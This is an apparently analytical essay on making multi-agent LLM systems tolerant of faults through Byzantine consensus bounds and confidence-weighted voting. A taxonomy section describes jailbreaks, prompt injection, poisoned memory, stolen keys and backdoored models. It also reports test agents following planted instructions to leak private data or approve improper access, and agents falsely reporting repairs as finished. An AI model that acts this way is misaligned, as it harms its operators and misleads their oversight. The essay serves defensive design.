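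The analogy has limits. The network did not alter the bad message, and A's signature on it is valid, so checking signatures would not reveal the fault. More seriously, Biely and colleagues assume that each process keeps its own state correctly. If the hostile text stays in A's context, or if A's harness records the injected opinion as A's own starting value, the fault is in A, not in a link. A fresh context also can't undo A's actions under the attacker's control, such as sending an email. If all five agents read the page in the same round, every message may be bad, and counting messages is no better than counting agents.

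So a designer has some choice between the two models, by deciding how much the harness keeps between rounds. The corrupted-link model is reasonable when an injection lasts for one round and reaches few agents. Otherwise it is safer to count the whole agent as faulty for as long as the attacker's influence may last.

### Six ways to take over an agent

The right assumption depends on who supplied the input, which part of the agent it took over, how long the effect lasts, and what the agent can still sign or do.

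The answer to the first question helps show which other agents may receive the same input. The answers to the second and fourth determine whether the agent can equivocate, or only give a wrong answer and misuse its tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorts attacks by duration into those that act within one model call, those that last for a session, and those that carry over into later sessions. A fourth group covers attacks hidden in the model's weights or training data, and harmful behaviour with no identifiable planted input.

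The next six cases assume that each agent has its own signing key, which its model cannot access. They also assume that the harness samples one vote for each decision, signs it and sends identical copies to all the other agents.

In a jailbreak, the agent's own user supplies the input. The user is entitled to give the agent tasks, but not to remove restrictions set by the developer or operator. The effect usually lasts until the conversation ends. A jailbroken agent that explains how to break into a server may get every detail right. Comparing answers would not reveal the failure in that case, because the agent should not have answered at all. If the harness sends the user's prompt to four agents, all four may drop the same restriction, so their agreement is not evidence that the request was acceptable.

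Persuasion by a peer arrives through the channel that agents use for their normal work. It is also the hardest case to distinguish from correct behaviour, because agents that discuss a question are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument. OpenAI tested an extreme form by giving agents a browsing task on a computer that contained a simulated message board. Messages on the board urged them to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour. The user hadn't asked for any contact with other agents, so a peer with a legitimate role in the discussion might be more persuasive.

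An agent that is not malicious may still persuade the others to accept its hallucination, producing the coherent error that He and Yu describe. The harness can reduce this risk by collecting a first vote from every agent before showing them one another's arguments, so that any later change of vote is at least visible.

A third party can give the agent a new task by injecting instructions into a document or tool result. The model may then produce opposite votes for different peers, but a careful harness will send only one version to all peers, so the agent cannot equivocate. It can still cast a false vote and misuse any permission it has.

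Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to the directory holding a company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. An agent that can read a customer list and send email can harm its operator in the same way. The author of a hostile web page has neither permission, but if text on the page gets the agent to send the list, the access checks pass because the agent has both.

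*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* attributes every attack on tool use that it covers to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". The phrase seems to describe much the same problem, in which the agent gives outside text the trust it owes its user. Because the agent sends the email without a vote, the harness has to provide the protection. It could allow email only to addresses the user has named, or require approval from agents that have not read the page.

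Poisoned memory is an injection that outlasts the session it happened in. The survey describes a document that alters an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and affects an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either point. It also cites an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries, with a 98.2 per cent success rate. Restarting the agent does not help if it reloads the same memory, and when several agents share a memory store, one false entry reaches them all. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tested attacks that carry over between sessions, so the low injection rates in recent system cards are not evidence about this kind of attack.

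Someone who steals an agent's key doesn't need to influence the model and can send messages directly in the agent's name. With A's key, the thief can send B a signed "approve" and C a signed "reject", which a careful harness would have prevented the model from doing. Even a thief who signs only one vote may create a conflict, because the real A is still running and may sign the opposite. Such conflicting votes are the Byzantine fault of the classical proofs, which the 3f + 1 bound was designed to handle. A stolen key adds only one to the number of faulty agents, provided that each agent has its own key and the keys are not all stored in one place. The thief can sign as A until the group revokes the key.

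A backdoored model has a vulnerability that somebody put there on purpose, whereas in the other cases the vulnerability is usually an accident of training. Avižienis and colleagues would call the backdoor malicious logic, which includes Trojan horses and logic bombs. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, so tests may well miss the backdoor. The survey cites research in which such an attack survived the later training that developers use to make models follow human preferences. One trigger in a shared document can affect every copy at once. An attacker who can reach the agents separately may also activate only as many as are needed to swing the vote.

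As long as the harness remains intact, a compromised agent's votes are value failures at worst, whatever the attacker wants. Of the six cases, only the stolen key allows equivocation. This limit no longer holds if the agent can run code on the machine that holds its key, because an injection could then lead to a stolen key. In the other five cases, however, a single attack can reach many agents.

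| Case | Who supplied the input | Part taken over | How long it lasts | What the agent can still sign or do | Agents one attack can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by the user | The agent's own user | The model's restrictions | Usually until the conversation ends | One vote per decision, and forbidden uses of its tools | All that receive the prompt |
| Persuasion by a peer | Another agent, malicious or mistaken | The model's judgement | While the message stays in the context | One vote per decision, and any tool it has permission to use | All that read the message |
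| Injection through a document or tool result | A third party | The model's task | While the text stays in the context | One vote per decision, and any tool it has permission to use | All that read the text |
| Poisoned memory | A third party, in an earlier session | The stored memory | Until somebody deletes the entry | One vote per decision, and any tool it has permission to use | All that share the memory |
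| Stolen key | The thief, who sends messages directly | The agent's identity | Until the group revokes the key | The thief can sign anything, including conflicting votes | One |
| Backdoored model | Whoever tampered with the model, and whoever supplies the trigger | The model's weights | Until the operator replaces the model | One vote per decision, and any tool it has permission to use | All that run the model and receive the trigger |

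## How many agents each fault assumption requires

The Byzantine bound, n ≥ 3f + 1, requires three more agents for each additional failure a group must tolerate. Most agent failures are milder than that bound assumes. A refusal only withholds a vote. If the harness is sound, a hallucination or an injected instruction produces one false vote that looks the same to every recipient. A hybrid fault model sets a separate limit for each class of fault, so milder faults require fewer extra agents. The reduction depends on what the protocol guarantees and on whether the agents fail together.

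### Silent, wrong and inconsistent agents

*A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (Lincoln and Rushby, 1993) analyses a hybrid model that Thambidurai and Park published in 1988. One processor sends a value to the others, and all the working processors must settle on the same value. The network is synchronous and messages are unsigned, as in the two-round procedure of Pease and colleagues.

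Thambidurai and Park distinguish three classes. Every working receiver can detect a benign fault, because the message is missing, late or garbled. A symmetric fault gives every receiver the same wrong value. An asymmetric fault may give different receivers different values, and is the Byzantine fault of the classical proofs. Let b, s and a be the numbers of benign, symmetric and asymmetric faults, and let m be the number of rounds in which receivers forward what they have received, which must be at least a. The bound is

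n > 2a + 2s + b + m.

With the fewest rounds allowed, m = a, this becomes n > 3a + 2s + b. Each agent with a benign fault raises the minimum number of agents by one, because the others leave it out of the count. Each agent with a symmetric fault raises the minimum by two, to include the agent itself and a correct agent that cancels its false vote. Each agent with an asymmetric fault raises it by three, because it also requires another round of forwarding.

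Six processors using one round of forwarding can therefore tolerate one asymmetric and one symmetric fault, or one asymmetric and two benign faults. Under the standard analysis, the older algorithm by Lamport, Shostak and Pease tolerates only one fault of any kind in a group of six.

An agent that refuses to vote, or whose provider is down, has a benign fault if all its peers notice. If an agent's process dies halfway through sending its vote, the fault is not benign, because some peers have received the vote and others have not. Lincoln and Rushby classify this fault as asymmetric, so tolerating a badly timed crash requires as many agents as tolerating a deliberate lie.

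Tolerating lost messages takes fewer agents. If B's harness trims A's message from B's context, the designer can count the fault against either agent. Counting A as asymmetric adds three agents to the number required, but counting B as symmetric adds only two, because B then passes the same mistaken report to everyone.

A hallucinated answer that the harness sends to everyone is a symmetric fault. The bound allows for symmetric agents that also corrupt the messages they forward. A hallucinating agent need not do this, since a harness can forward messages without involving the model. But if models paraphrase one another's messages, a model can corrupt what it forwards. Suppose A sends a correct date to B, C and D, and the models behind B and C both change it to the same wrong date when forwarding it. D now has one correct report and two wrong ones, and adopts the wrong date. Without the forwarding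 round, D would have used the correct date from A. Lincoln and Rushby note that extra rounds protect against asymmetric faults but weaken the protection against symmetric ones.

Thambidurai and Park also published an algorithm with a proof that it achieved their bound, but the algorithm was wrong. Under the bound, five agents are enough to tolerate one benign and one asymmetric fault. Suppose A has the benign fault, and its message reaches everyone in unreadable form. B, C and D are honest, and each forwards the word "error". E is Byzantine, and tells B that A said "merge", C that A said "reject" and D that A said "postpone". The algorithm discards errors before counting, so each honest agent is left with only E's report, and the three reach different conclusions.

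Lincoln and Rushby found the flaw while checking the proof by computer, then wrote convincing proofs for their own incorrect repairs. Their final version, OMH, separates an error from a report of an error. B, C and D each count three reports that A's message was unreadable against one false report from E, and all conclude that A failed. OMH has the same bound as the original. A harness for agents also needs to treat "A sent nothing" and "C says that A sent nothing" as different evidence.

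### Separate limits for omission and commission

OMH depends on a known limit on message delays. For networks without such a limit, Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009) set separate limits on failures in *UpRight Cluster Services*. They define an omission failure as one in which a machine fails to send some messages but sends no incorrect ones, and they call any other failure a commission failure. Let U be the total number of failures the system can tolerate while still making progress, and r the number of those that may be commission failures.

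The quorum argument for crashes and Byzantine faults gives their bound almost unchanged. Up to U agents may be silent, so q ≤ n − U. Only r of them may vote both ways, so two quorums need to share at least r + 1 agents, which means 2q − n ≥ r + 1. Together these give

n ≥ 2U + r + 1.

Setting r = 0 gives the crash bound, and r = U gives the Byzantine bound. A system that tolerates two crashes needs five machines, or six if one of the two failures can be a commission failure. The system stays safe if any number of machines stop responding, although it may no longer make decisions.

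Each omission failure to be tolerated adds two agents to the number required here, twice as many as a benign fault adds in OMH, because without a limit on delays the other agents can't safely leave a silent agent out of the count. It may be slow, and may already have voted in another quorum. An agent that crashes halfway through sending its vote has only omitted some messages, so tolerating it adds two agents instead of three.

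UpRight also separates the machines that put requests in order from those that execute them. Ordering requires 2U + r + 1 machines, but execution requires only U + r + 1, because the recipient can accept any answer that r + 1 machines give. In the example with six machines, only four have to run the application. This division suits agents well because ordinary harness code can order requests and only execution needs a language model, so a designer could run six inexpensive programs and pay for four model calls.

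The execution figure holds only if correct answers match. Clement and colleagues make them match by giving every replica the same clock time and random seed with each request, but two different language models could still word their answers differently.

Clement and colleagues expect omission failures to be more common than commission failures, so they recommend a higher limit on total failures than on commission failures. Agents may not fit this pattern. In the Incident-Arena tests, false or premature reports of a finished repair were more than twice as common as missing reports. A designer who copied the usual settings for a database could set r, the limit on commission failures, much too low.

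### Why conflicting messages can be cheaper than silence

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, divide faults by the guarantee they threaten. A deceitful process sends conflicting messages, which may lead others to different decisions, but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign process never sends conflicting messages, and can only prevent a decision. A Byzantine process can do anything. With t Byzantine, d deceitful and b benign processes, consensus under partial synchrony requires

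n > 3t + d + 2b.

The number of benign processes is written here as b, not q as in the paper, because q is the quorum in the other formulas. The bound follows from two conditions on the quorum. Benign and Byzantine processes may stay silent, so q ≤ n − b − t. Deceitful and Byzantine processes may vote both ways, so the overlap between two quorums, 2q − n, must exceed d + t. Each benign process lowers the largest permitted quorum by one and so shrinks the overlap by two, while each deceitful process raises the required overlap by only one.

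Basilic uses signatures to stop a deceitful process from blocking progress by sending so many conflicting messages that nobody can decide. When the recipients compare messages and find two that conflict, the sender's signatures prove the fraud, and the group excludes the sender and continues. The group cannot exclude a silent process this way, because silence leaves no such proof. With seven agents and a quorum of five, the group can tolerate either two Byzantine agents or two deceitful and two benign ones.

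An agent whose harness samples a new vote for each recipient fits the deceitful class, even though nobody intends to deceive. Excluding it would remove an otherwise useful agent over a fault the operator could have repaired. A refusal or an outage fits the benign class.

A hallucinated approval does not fit any fault class well. It is benign by definition because it involves no conflicting messages. But Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli treat benign faults as harmless to the decision, because correct processes can identify and discard invalid messages themselves. An agent's peers cannot discard a false "approve" this way, because it looks exactly like a true one.

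### Preventing conflicting votes with hardware

If no agent can send conflicting votes, one shared agent is enough to keep two quorums from deciding differently. The Byzantine bound then falls to the crash bound, 2f + 1. Veronese, Correia and colleagues achieve this in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* with a small trusted service on each machine. The service signs each outgoing message together with a number from a counter that only goes up, so a machine cannot send "merge" to B and "reject" to C under the same number.

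Trusted components can raise the limit on Byzantine participants from just under a third to just under a half. *Communication-Efficient BFT Protocols Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption*, by Yandamuri, Abraham and colleagues, notes that protocols of this kind usually need more communication, and presents designs that aim to avoid this. According to *Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019), trusted components cannot raise fault tolerance unless more than two-thirds of the parties have one, which means at least seven agents in a group of nine.

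A sound harness already limits an agent to one vote. The hardware becomes useful when an attacker can run code on the agent's machine and alter the harness, or when a bug makes the harness sign twice. It also prevents a thief from copying the key, if the key never leaves the device. But it doesn't check whether a vote is true before signing it. With three agents and a quorum of two, one hijacked agent and one hallucinating agent can approve a bad change without either of them equivocating.

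### Separate limits for wrong approvals and missing votes

He and Yu turn their two budgets into quorum rules in a model called Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance (EBFT). As before, f is the number of Byzantine agents. The budget e covers non-Byzantine agents that wrongly approve the same bad change. The budget u covers non-Byzantine agents that give no usable vote for a good change because they reject it, abstain, time out or answer in a form that the harness cannot match with the other answers.

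Theorem 6.1 concerns validity. A bad change can collect at most f signatures from Byzantine agents and e from mistaken ones, so it cannot reach a quorum if

q > f + e.

Theorem 6.2 concerns agreement, and its condition is the same as for Byzantine consensus:

2q − n > f.

The budget e does not appear, because a mistaken agent still signs only once. Theorem 6.3 concerns liveness. When the change is good, f Byzantine agents may stay silent and u others may be of no use, so the remaining agents can fill a quorum only if

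q ≤ n − f − u.

Theorem 6.4 combines the conditions: the protocol works if some whole number q satisfies all three. For whole-number budgets, such a q exists if

n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u.

Setting e and u to zero gives the classical figures of 3f + 1 agents and a quorum of 2f + 1. Agreement is certain under these assumptions, but validity and liveness hold only when the group stays within its budgets. If the group exceeds each budget 5 per cent of the time, validity and liveness both hold at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the two kinds of error are related.

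Tolerating each mistaken approver requires at most one more agent, because a change is either good or bad. Agents that wrongly approve a bad change count toward e, but they may vote correctly when the change is good, and u covers that case separately.

To allow for an attacker who can influence agents through prompt injection, He and Yu suggest either increasing f or making e large enough for the worst attack. The second option can require fewer agents if the harness is sound. A hijacked agent can then only approve a bad change or withhold its vote from a good one, so it adds one to both e and u. If one hijacked agent is the only fault to tolerate, three agents and a quorum of two are enough, whereas counting it as Byzantine requires four agents.

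The table shows how many agents a group must add to tolerate one more failure of each kind. EBFT has two figures where the number depends on which of its two conditions on n is stricter.

| Agent failure | OMH | UpRight (ordering) | Basilic | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or outage that every peer notices | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Crash partway through sending a vote | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
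| Hallucinated approval, the same for everyone | 2 | 3 | No suitable class | 0 or 1 |
| Hijacked model behind a sound harness | 2 | 3 | No suitable class | 2 |
| Stolen key | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

### One group under five rules

Suppose a group must tolerate one Byzantine agent, four that wrongly approve the same bad change, and one that gives no usable vote, so f = 1, e = 4 and u = 1. Validity requires a quorum of more than five, and liveness requires a quorum of at most n − 2. The group therefore needs at least eight agents, with a quorum of six, because seven agents would allow a quorum of at most five. Agreement also holds, since any two quorums of six drawn from eight agents share at least four.

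| Rule | How it counts the faults | Calculation | Agents | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBFT | f = 1, e = 4, u = 1 | n > 2 + 4 + 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Basilic | t = 1, d = 4, b = 1 | n > 3 + 4 + 2 | 10 | 8 |
| OMH | a = 1, s = 4, b = 1 | n > 3 + 8 + 1 | 13 | None; majority of usable values |
| Every false approver is Byzantine | f + e = 5 | n ≥ 15 + 1 | 16 | 11 |
| UpRight (ordering) | U = 6, r = 5 | n ≥ 12 + 5 + 1 | 18 | 12 |

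The fourth row uses Proposition 6.6, which requires n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. He and Yu treat every false approver as fully Byzantine, an assumption they call deliberately pessimistic. The formula omits u, but this causes no problem here because 14 of the 16 agents can still vote for a good change and the quorum is 11. UpRight's figure is higher only because it includes the silent agent. If Proposition 6.6 counted that agent as Byzantine too, it would require 19 agents.

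The Basilic figure is an analogy. He and Yu describe deceitful processes as ones that cannot equivocate, which reverses Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's original definition. Under the original definition, the four mistaken agents would count as benign, and the bound would be n > 3 + 2 × 5, which requires at least 14 agents.

EBFT also gives 14 agents if the four that approve bad changes are equally unreliable on good ones. They then count towards both budgets, so u rises from one to five and the second condition becomes n > 3 + 10. He and Yu cover this case in a corollary. If the four approve almost everything, they approve bad changes but also provide all the votes that a good change needs, so eight agents are enough. If they have misread the policy and tend to get both kinds of change wrong, EBFT needs only two fewer agents than treating them as Byzantine would.

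Trusted hardware would not reduce the requirement of eight agents. If the signing service endorses at most one change for each position in the log, two quorums need to share only one agent, and the second condition relaxes from n > 3f + 2u to n > 2f + 2u. But the requirement of eight comes from the first condition, n > 2f + e + u, which does not change. Such hardware reduces the number of agents needed only when e is smaller than f + u, so a designer worried mainly about shared hallucinations should spend the money elsewhere.

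### When adding agents does not help

The comparison holds e at four while the group grows from eight agents to 18. That is reasonable if the additional agents are better than the first eight or fail on different questions. But e depends on which agents are in the group, and adding agents similar to the first eight can raise it.

He and Yu illustrate the problem with invented figures for two groups of seven agents, each with one Byzantine member. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2. Validity requires a quorum of seven, but liveness permits at most four, so no quorum size works. A group drawn from three model families has e = 2 and u = 1, and works with a quorum of five.

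For the seven copies, the formula gives ten agents, three more than the group has. If the three agents added are also copies, they may approve the same bad change, which would raise e to eight and the number of agents required to 13. Another three copies could raise it to 16. Each copy that approves the change adds one to both the size of the group and the number required, so the group stays three agents short.

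The group of eight fails completely if its seven honest agents all err together, as they could after reading the same misleading document. Then e = 7, and validity requires a quorum larger than eight, which the group cannot form.

Shared errors can be less than total. Suppose that a bad change deceives at most a share c of the honest agents, with one Byzantine agent and u = 1. Combining the validity and liveness conditions gives

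n − 1 > 2 / (1 − c).

| Share of honest agents deceived | Agents required |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 80% | 12 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 42 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Reducing the share from 90 to 80 per cent saves ten agents, more than the eight saved by using EBFT instead of the full Byzantine rule in the earlier example. The figures are optimistic because similar agents may also stop responding at the same time, which would raise u.

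EBFT still has an advantage because it can tolerate a mistaken majority, while Proposition 6.6 can work only if Byzantine and mistaken agents together make up less than a third of the group. To tolerate that majority, EBFT needs enough remaining agents to deny a bad change a quorum, and it needs nearly all agents to vote for a good change. The second condition is hard to meet, since any three agents can block every decision when the quorum is 20 out of 22.

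Clement and colleagues accept a similar limit for ordinary software. They expect most systems to need protection against only one or a few unrelated commission failures, and they think there may be no feasible way to tolerate highly correlated ones, such as those caused by a bug that lets an intruder control every replica.

### If honest agents sign twice

EBFT's agreement condition also assumes that only Byzantine agents equivocate, which is false if a harness lets its model endorse two rival changes for the same position in the log.

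The group of eight can tolerate one Byzantine agent and two honest ones signing twice. Any two quorums of six share at least four agents, so conflicting decisions require at least four agents to sign twice. If a third honest agent also signs twice, conflicting decisions become possible.

If all four mistaken agents could sign twice, the overlap 2q − n would have to exceed five. Meeting both this condition and the liveness condition requires ten agents and a quorum of eight, the same figures as in Basilic. Ten is therefore a sensible number for agents that may both misjudge a change and contradict themselves, although the harness can prevent the contradictions without extra agents. If all eight agents run the same faulty harness, all of them may sign twice, and adding more agents with that harness would not make the group safer.

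### Measuring e and u

He and Yu do not report measurements of e or u. Single-agent error rates cannot substitute for them, because those rates do not measure how many agents fail on the same case.

The refusals by the four Incident-Arena judges give a rough estimate of one part of u. The totals imply that at least one judge refused in 728 of the 3,000 runs, two or more refused in between 106 and 117, and three refused in at most 11. More than one judge therefore refused in just under 4 per cent of runs, so u is one if the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it, and two if the designer accepts only a 1 per cent chance.

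With no Byzantine agents, EBFT requires n > 2u, so four judges are enough when u is one but not when it is two. This estimate covers only refusals, and wrong verdicts or time-outs would increase it.

Estimating e is harder, because the important cases are rare. If no more than four agents approve any of 500 bad test changes, the true chance that more than four will approve a bad change could still be about 0.6 per cent, by the same rule of thumb as for prompt injections. Showing that this chance is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 bad changes, or 24,000 judgements for a group of eight. Treating the mistaken agents as Byzantine would still require estimating e, because the figure of 16 agents also depends on it.

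The estimates also go out of date, so He and Yu recommend that they typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, its tools or its sources change. Until the operator has repeated the tests, the group should pass decisions to people or use a stricter rule, such as a quorum of n − f. For the group of eight, a quorum of seven would block a bad change even if it deceived five honest agents, rather than at most four. But with one agent Byzantine and another unusable, only six votes are available, so the group could not approve anything.

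## Whether other agents can tell an honest error from a lie

A quorum rule with separate limits for mistaken and malicious agents can be applied without identifying which agents are which. The system's operators still have to tell them apart, because they set the limits from past failures and decide how to handle an agent that has failed. They can let an agent that misread a document keep voting, but they should revoke the key of one that an attacker controls.

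An agent's peers rarely have enough evidence to tell an honest error from a lie, because a mistaken agent and a hijacked one may send identical votes. Lee and colleagues accept that reliable agents cannot distinguish the two cases. Most published methods therefore try to determine whether an answer is right, which is easier, and they differ mainly in whose judgement they use.

### Confidence reported by the sender

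*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* proposes CP-WBFT, a method that favours answers from confident agents. It measures confidence with one of two probes. The prompt-level probe asks the model to give a confidence score between 0 and 1 with its answer. The prompt defines any score above 0.8 as complete certainty.

The hidden-level probe uses the model's internal state instead. While a model writes an answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe takes these lists from one layer, averages them over the whole answer and compresses the result from about 4,096 numbers to 256. A simple statistical classifier, trained on earlier answers marked right or wrong, then estimates the probability that the answer is right. The best versions correctly judged 84 to 85 per cent of answers to school mathematics problems and 93 to 95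 per cent of answers to safety questions. These figures are somewhat too high, because the same test questions were also used to choose the best layer.

Each agent in CP-WBFT then adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. After that, the system chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie, so one agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six with 0.90.

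The paper claims that its method tolerates a fault rate of 85.7 per cent, or six Byzantine agents out of seven, whereas classical protocols tolerate less than a third. With the hidden-level probe, the group chose the right answer every time, but each task had only ten questions, selected so that a stronger model would get them right and a weaker one would get them wrong. The honest agent ran the stronger model, Llama 3.1. The six "Byzantine" agents ran the weaker one, Llama 3, and the paper doesn't describe any instruction for them to lie.

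The copies ran with the same settings, so they probably gave much the same wrong answer. In that case, the test measured only whether the probe rated one right answer above one wrong answer, ten times per task. This would also explain why a group of 15 agents, 14 of them Byzantine, did equally well, since the method gives little weight to the number of copies.

The results for the prompt-level probe are weaker, and its fault rate is even less meaningful. In a fully connected group, 70 per cent of the 70 first answers to the mathematics problems were right. The honest agent gave only 10 of the 70 answers, so the "Byzantine" agents must have been right at least 39 times out of 60. The group then chose the right answer to nine of the ten problems. On the safety questions, which were harmless but sounded dangerous, it chose correctly only three times out of ten.

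The results therefore do not contradict the classical bound, which covers agents that may do anything, including lie about their confidence. A hijacked model can write "1.0" next to any answer. The hidden-level probe is harder to fool, but the sender's harness runs it and reports the result, so an attacker who controls the harness can send any number. The probe also needs access to the model's internal state, which providers of commercial models do not usually offer.

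### Confidence judged by the receiver

Lee and colleagues remove the sender's claim altogether. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent scores the answers it receives. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each of theirs. The scoring prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself first.
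3. It lists the neighbours whose answers scored lower than its own, and drops the F lowest on that list, or the whole list if it has F or fewer.
4. It shows the model its current answer and the remaining answers with their scores, and asks for a revised answer. The prompt recommends high-scoring answers but lets the model keep its own.
5. It scores the revised answer and returns to step 2, until it has completed a fixed number of rounds.

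Suppose F is 2, and agent A scores its own answer 0.7, B's 0.9, C's 0.6, D's 0.4 and E's 0.1. A drops D's and E's answers and revises its own using B's and C's. If A had scored its own answer 0.3, it would have dropped only E's.

The network needs enough links that the filter does not split it, but not every agent has to be connected to every other. For any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for F = 3, while Byzantine consensus needs ten agents to tolerate three faults.

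SAC needs fewer agents because it guarantees only that a reliable agent never keeps an answer it scored below the answers of all the reliable agents. Honest agents may still disagree or be wrong. Lee and colleagues state the guarantee for every agent, but it can fail for a weak one. If an agent scores its own answer 0.1, a liar's answer 0.2 and every reliable answer 0.9, no answer scores below its own, so the liar's answer stays. The harm is probably small, because the revision prompt still shows the model the low score.

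The method has each agent call its model once at the start and twice in every round, so seven agents make 91 calls over six rounds, compared with seven calls for a simple vote.

### The two methods compared

Lee and colleagues tested both methods in groups of seven agents with F set to 3. Most groups had four agents running a strong model, two running a weak one, and one liar. They count the weak agents as honest but faulty, and their definition of Byzantine includes both these agents and the liar, so these groups had three Byzantine agents. The liar always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The ranges in the table cover different network layouts.

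| Problems | Strong model | Change in average accuracy, CP-WBFT | Change in average accuracy, SAC | Honest majority right, CP-WBFT | Honest majority right, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o mini | −8.7 to −17.5 points | +0.4 to +3.0 points | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 500 from MATH | Qwen3-4B | −2.8 to −11.1 points | +5.4 to +6.5 points | 47–50% | 73–75% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | −32.4 to −54.7 points | −2.8 to 0.0 points | 17–27% | 77–83% |
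| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −39.5 to −61.9 points | −1.0 to −2.8 points | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25, with three liars and no weak agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | −51.4 points | −3.8 points | 10.0% | 93.3% |

Average accuracy includes the lying agents. The last two columns give the share of problems on which a majority vote among the honest agents was right at the end.

CP-WBFT failed because any agent less certain than the liar adopts the liar's answer, and in a fully connected group a single liar reaches everyone in the first round. The tests with OpenAI's models can only have used the prompt-level probe, since those models' internal states are not public. These tests therefore don't show how well the hidden-level probe would work against a liar that cannot alter the probe's reading.

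SAC contained the liars much better than CP-WBFT did, but it is less clear that the discussion helped. In the HMMT-25 test, each GPT-5.6 Sol agent had solved every problem before the discussion began. Four of the seven agents were therefore right every time, and a majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100 per cent. After discussion, the score was 93.3 per cent with SAC and 10.0 per cent with CP-WBFT.

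In the first MATH test, a strong agent was right 77 to 81 per cent of the time before hearing from other agents. After six rounds of SAC, the honest agents' majority answer was right 78 to 79 per cent of the time. The weak agents improved by 4 to 13 points, but someone who wanted only one answer could have asked a single strong agent. The gain was larger in the larger MATH test, where strong agents began at about 68 per cent and the honest majority ended at 73 to 75. Lee and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a simple vote on the first answers, so some of this gain may come from voting rather than SAC.

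The number of rounds also affects the measured accuracy. On one set of reasoning questions, the strong agents' accuracy started at 79.6 per cent and went to 65.3, 77.2, 68.4, 75.8, 67.2 and finally 75.0 per cent. If the run had stopped after five rounds, the final accuracy would have been 67.2 per cent.

### Swapping mistaken agents for liars

In another test, Lee and colleagues always used four strong agents and three Byzantine ones, but varied how many of the three were liars and how many were weak. If SAC's results depend on the cause of a fault, they should change as liars replace weak agents.

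| Byzantine agents | Honest majority right, CP-WBFT | Honest majority right, SAC |
|---|---|---|
| One liar, two weak | 37–47% | 87–97% |
| Two liars, one weak | 40–43% | 83–90% |
| Three liars | 50–60% | 83–93% |

SAC shows no clear trend, but the test used only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and a real difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed. CP-WBFT did better with three liars than with one, probably because the liars replaced the weak agents, leaving only strong agents in the honest majority counted in the last row.

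The lie was also simple. The liar sent an answer that a weak model had given to a different question, and did not argue for it, adapt it to what the others said, or coordinate with other liars on a plausible alternative. Lee and colleagues also do not describe it sending different answers to different neighbours. SAC ignores the sender's confidence, so the false confidence of 1.0 had no effect. In SAC's half of the experiment, the "liar" was an agent with an irrelevant wrong answer, which is a value failure but not an especially Byzantine one.

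A weak agent's mistake may be harder to reject than such a lie, because it is at least an answer to the right question. An attacker could make a lie even harder to reject by copying the mistakes that the receivers' own models tend to make. The scoring step would then fail for the same reason as the agents' first answers. Lee and colleagues point out that scoring can also fail when an overconfident agent gives correct neighbours low scores, discards them and stays wrong.

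All the tests used groups of seven or nine agents, and several had only 30 to 100 problems. The agents used no tools, and every question had a known answer, which a receiver could usually check by solving the problem.

### Pooling the judges' scores

A receiver can also judge badly or lie about its judgement. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that combines scores from several evaluator agents. Worker agents answer a question independently, and the evaluators give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

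DecentLLMs deals with equivocation separately, using a broadcast protocol that ensures every evaluator receives the same answers and scores, provided that message delays have a known limit. The evaluators then combine the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the individual sets of scores. If each evaluator gave only one number, this would be the ordinary median. As long as most evaluators are honest, the others cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far, however extreme their scores.

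Jo gives an example with ten workers and nine evaluators, in which one worker and one evaluator are Byzantine. The lying evaluator gives the lying worker 100 points and every other worker zero. The table shows five of the ten answers.

| Answer | Right? | Honest evaluators' scores | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 7 (the winner) | Yes | 66–100 | 88.2 |
| Worker 8 | No | 49–100 | 83.0 |
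| Worker 2 | Yes | 60–100 | 80.4 |
| Worker 3 | Yes | 19–100 | 55.6 |
| Worker 9 (the liar) | No | 0–39 | 28.5 |

The evaluators recognised the lie but not the honest error. Worker 8 was wrong and still scored higher than two workers who were right. The lie was easy to recognise because Jo simulated Byzantine workers by adding advertisements to their answers and changing numbers at random. A lie without the advertisements might have scored as well as Worker 8's answer.

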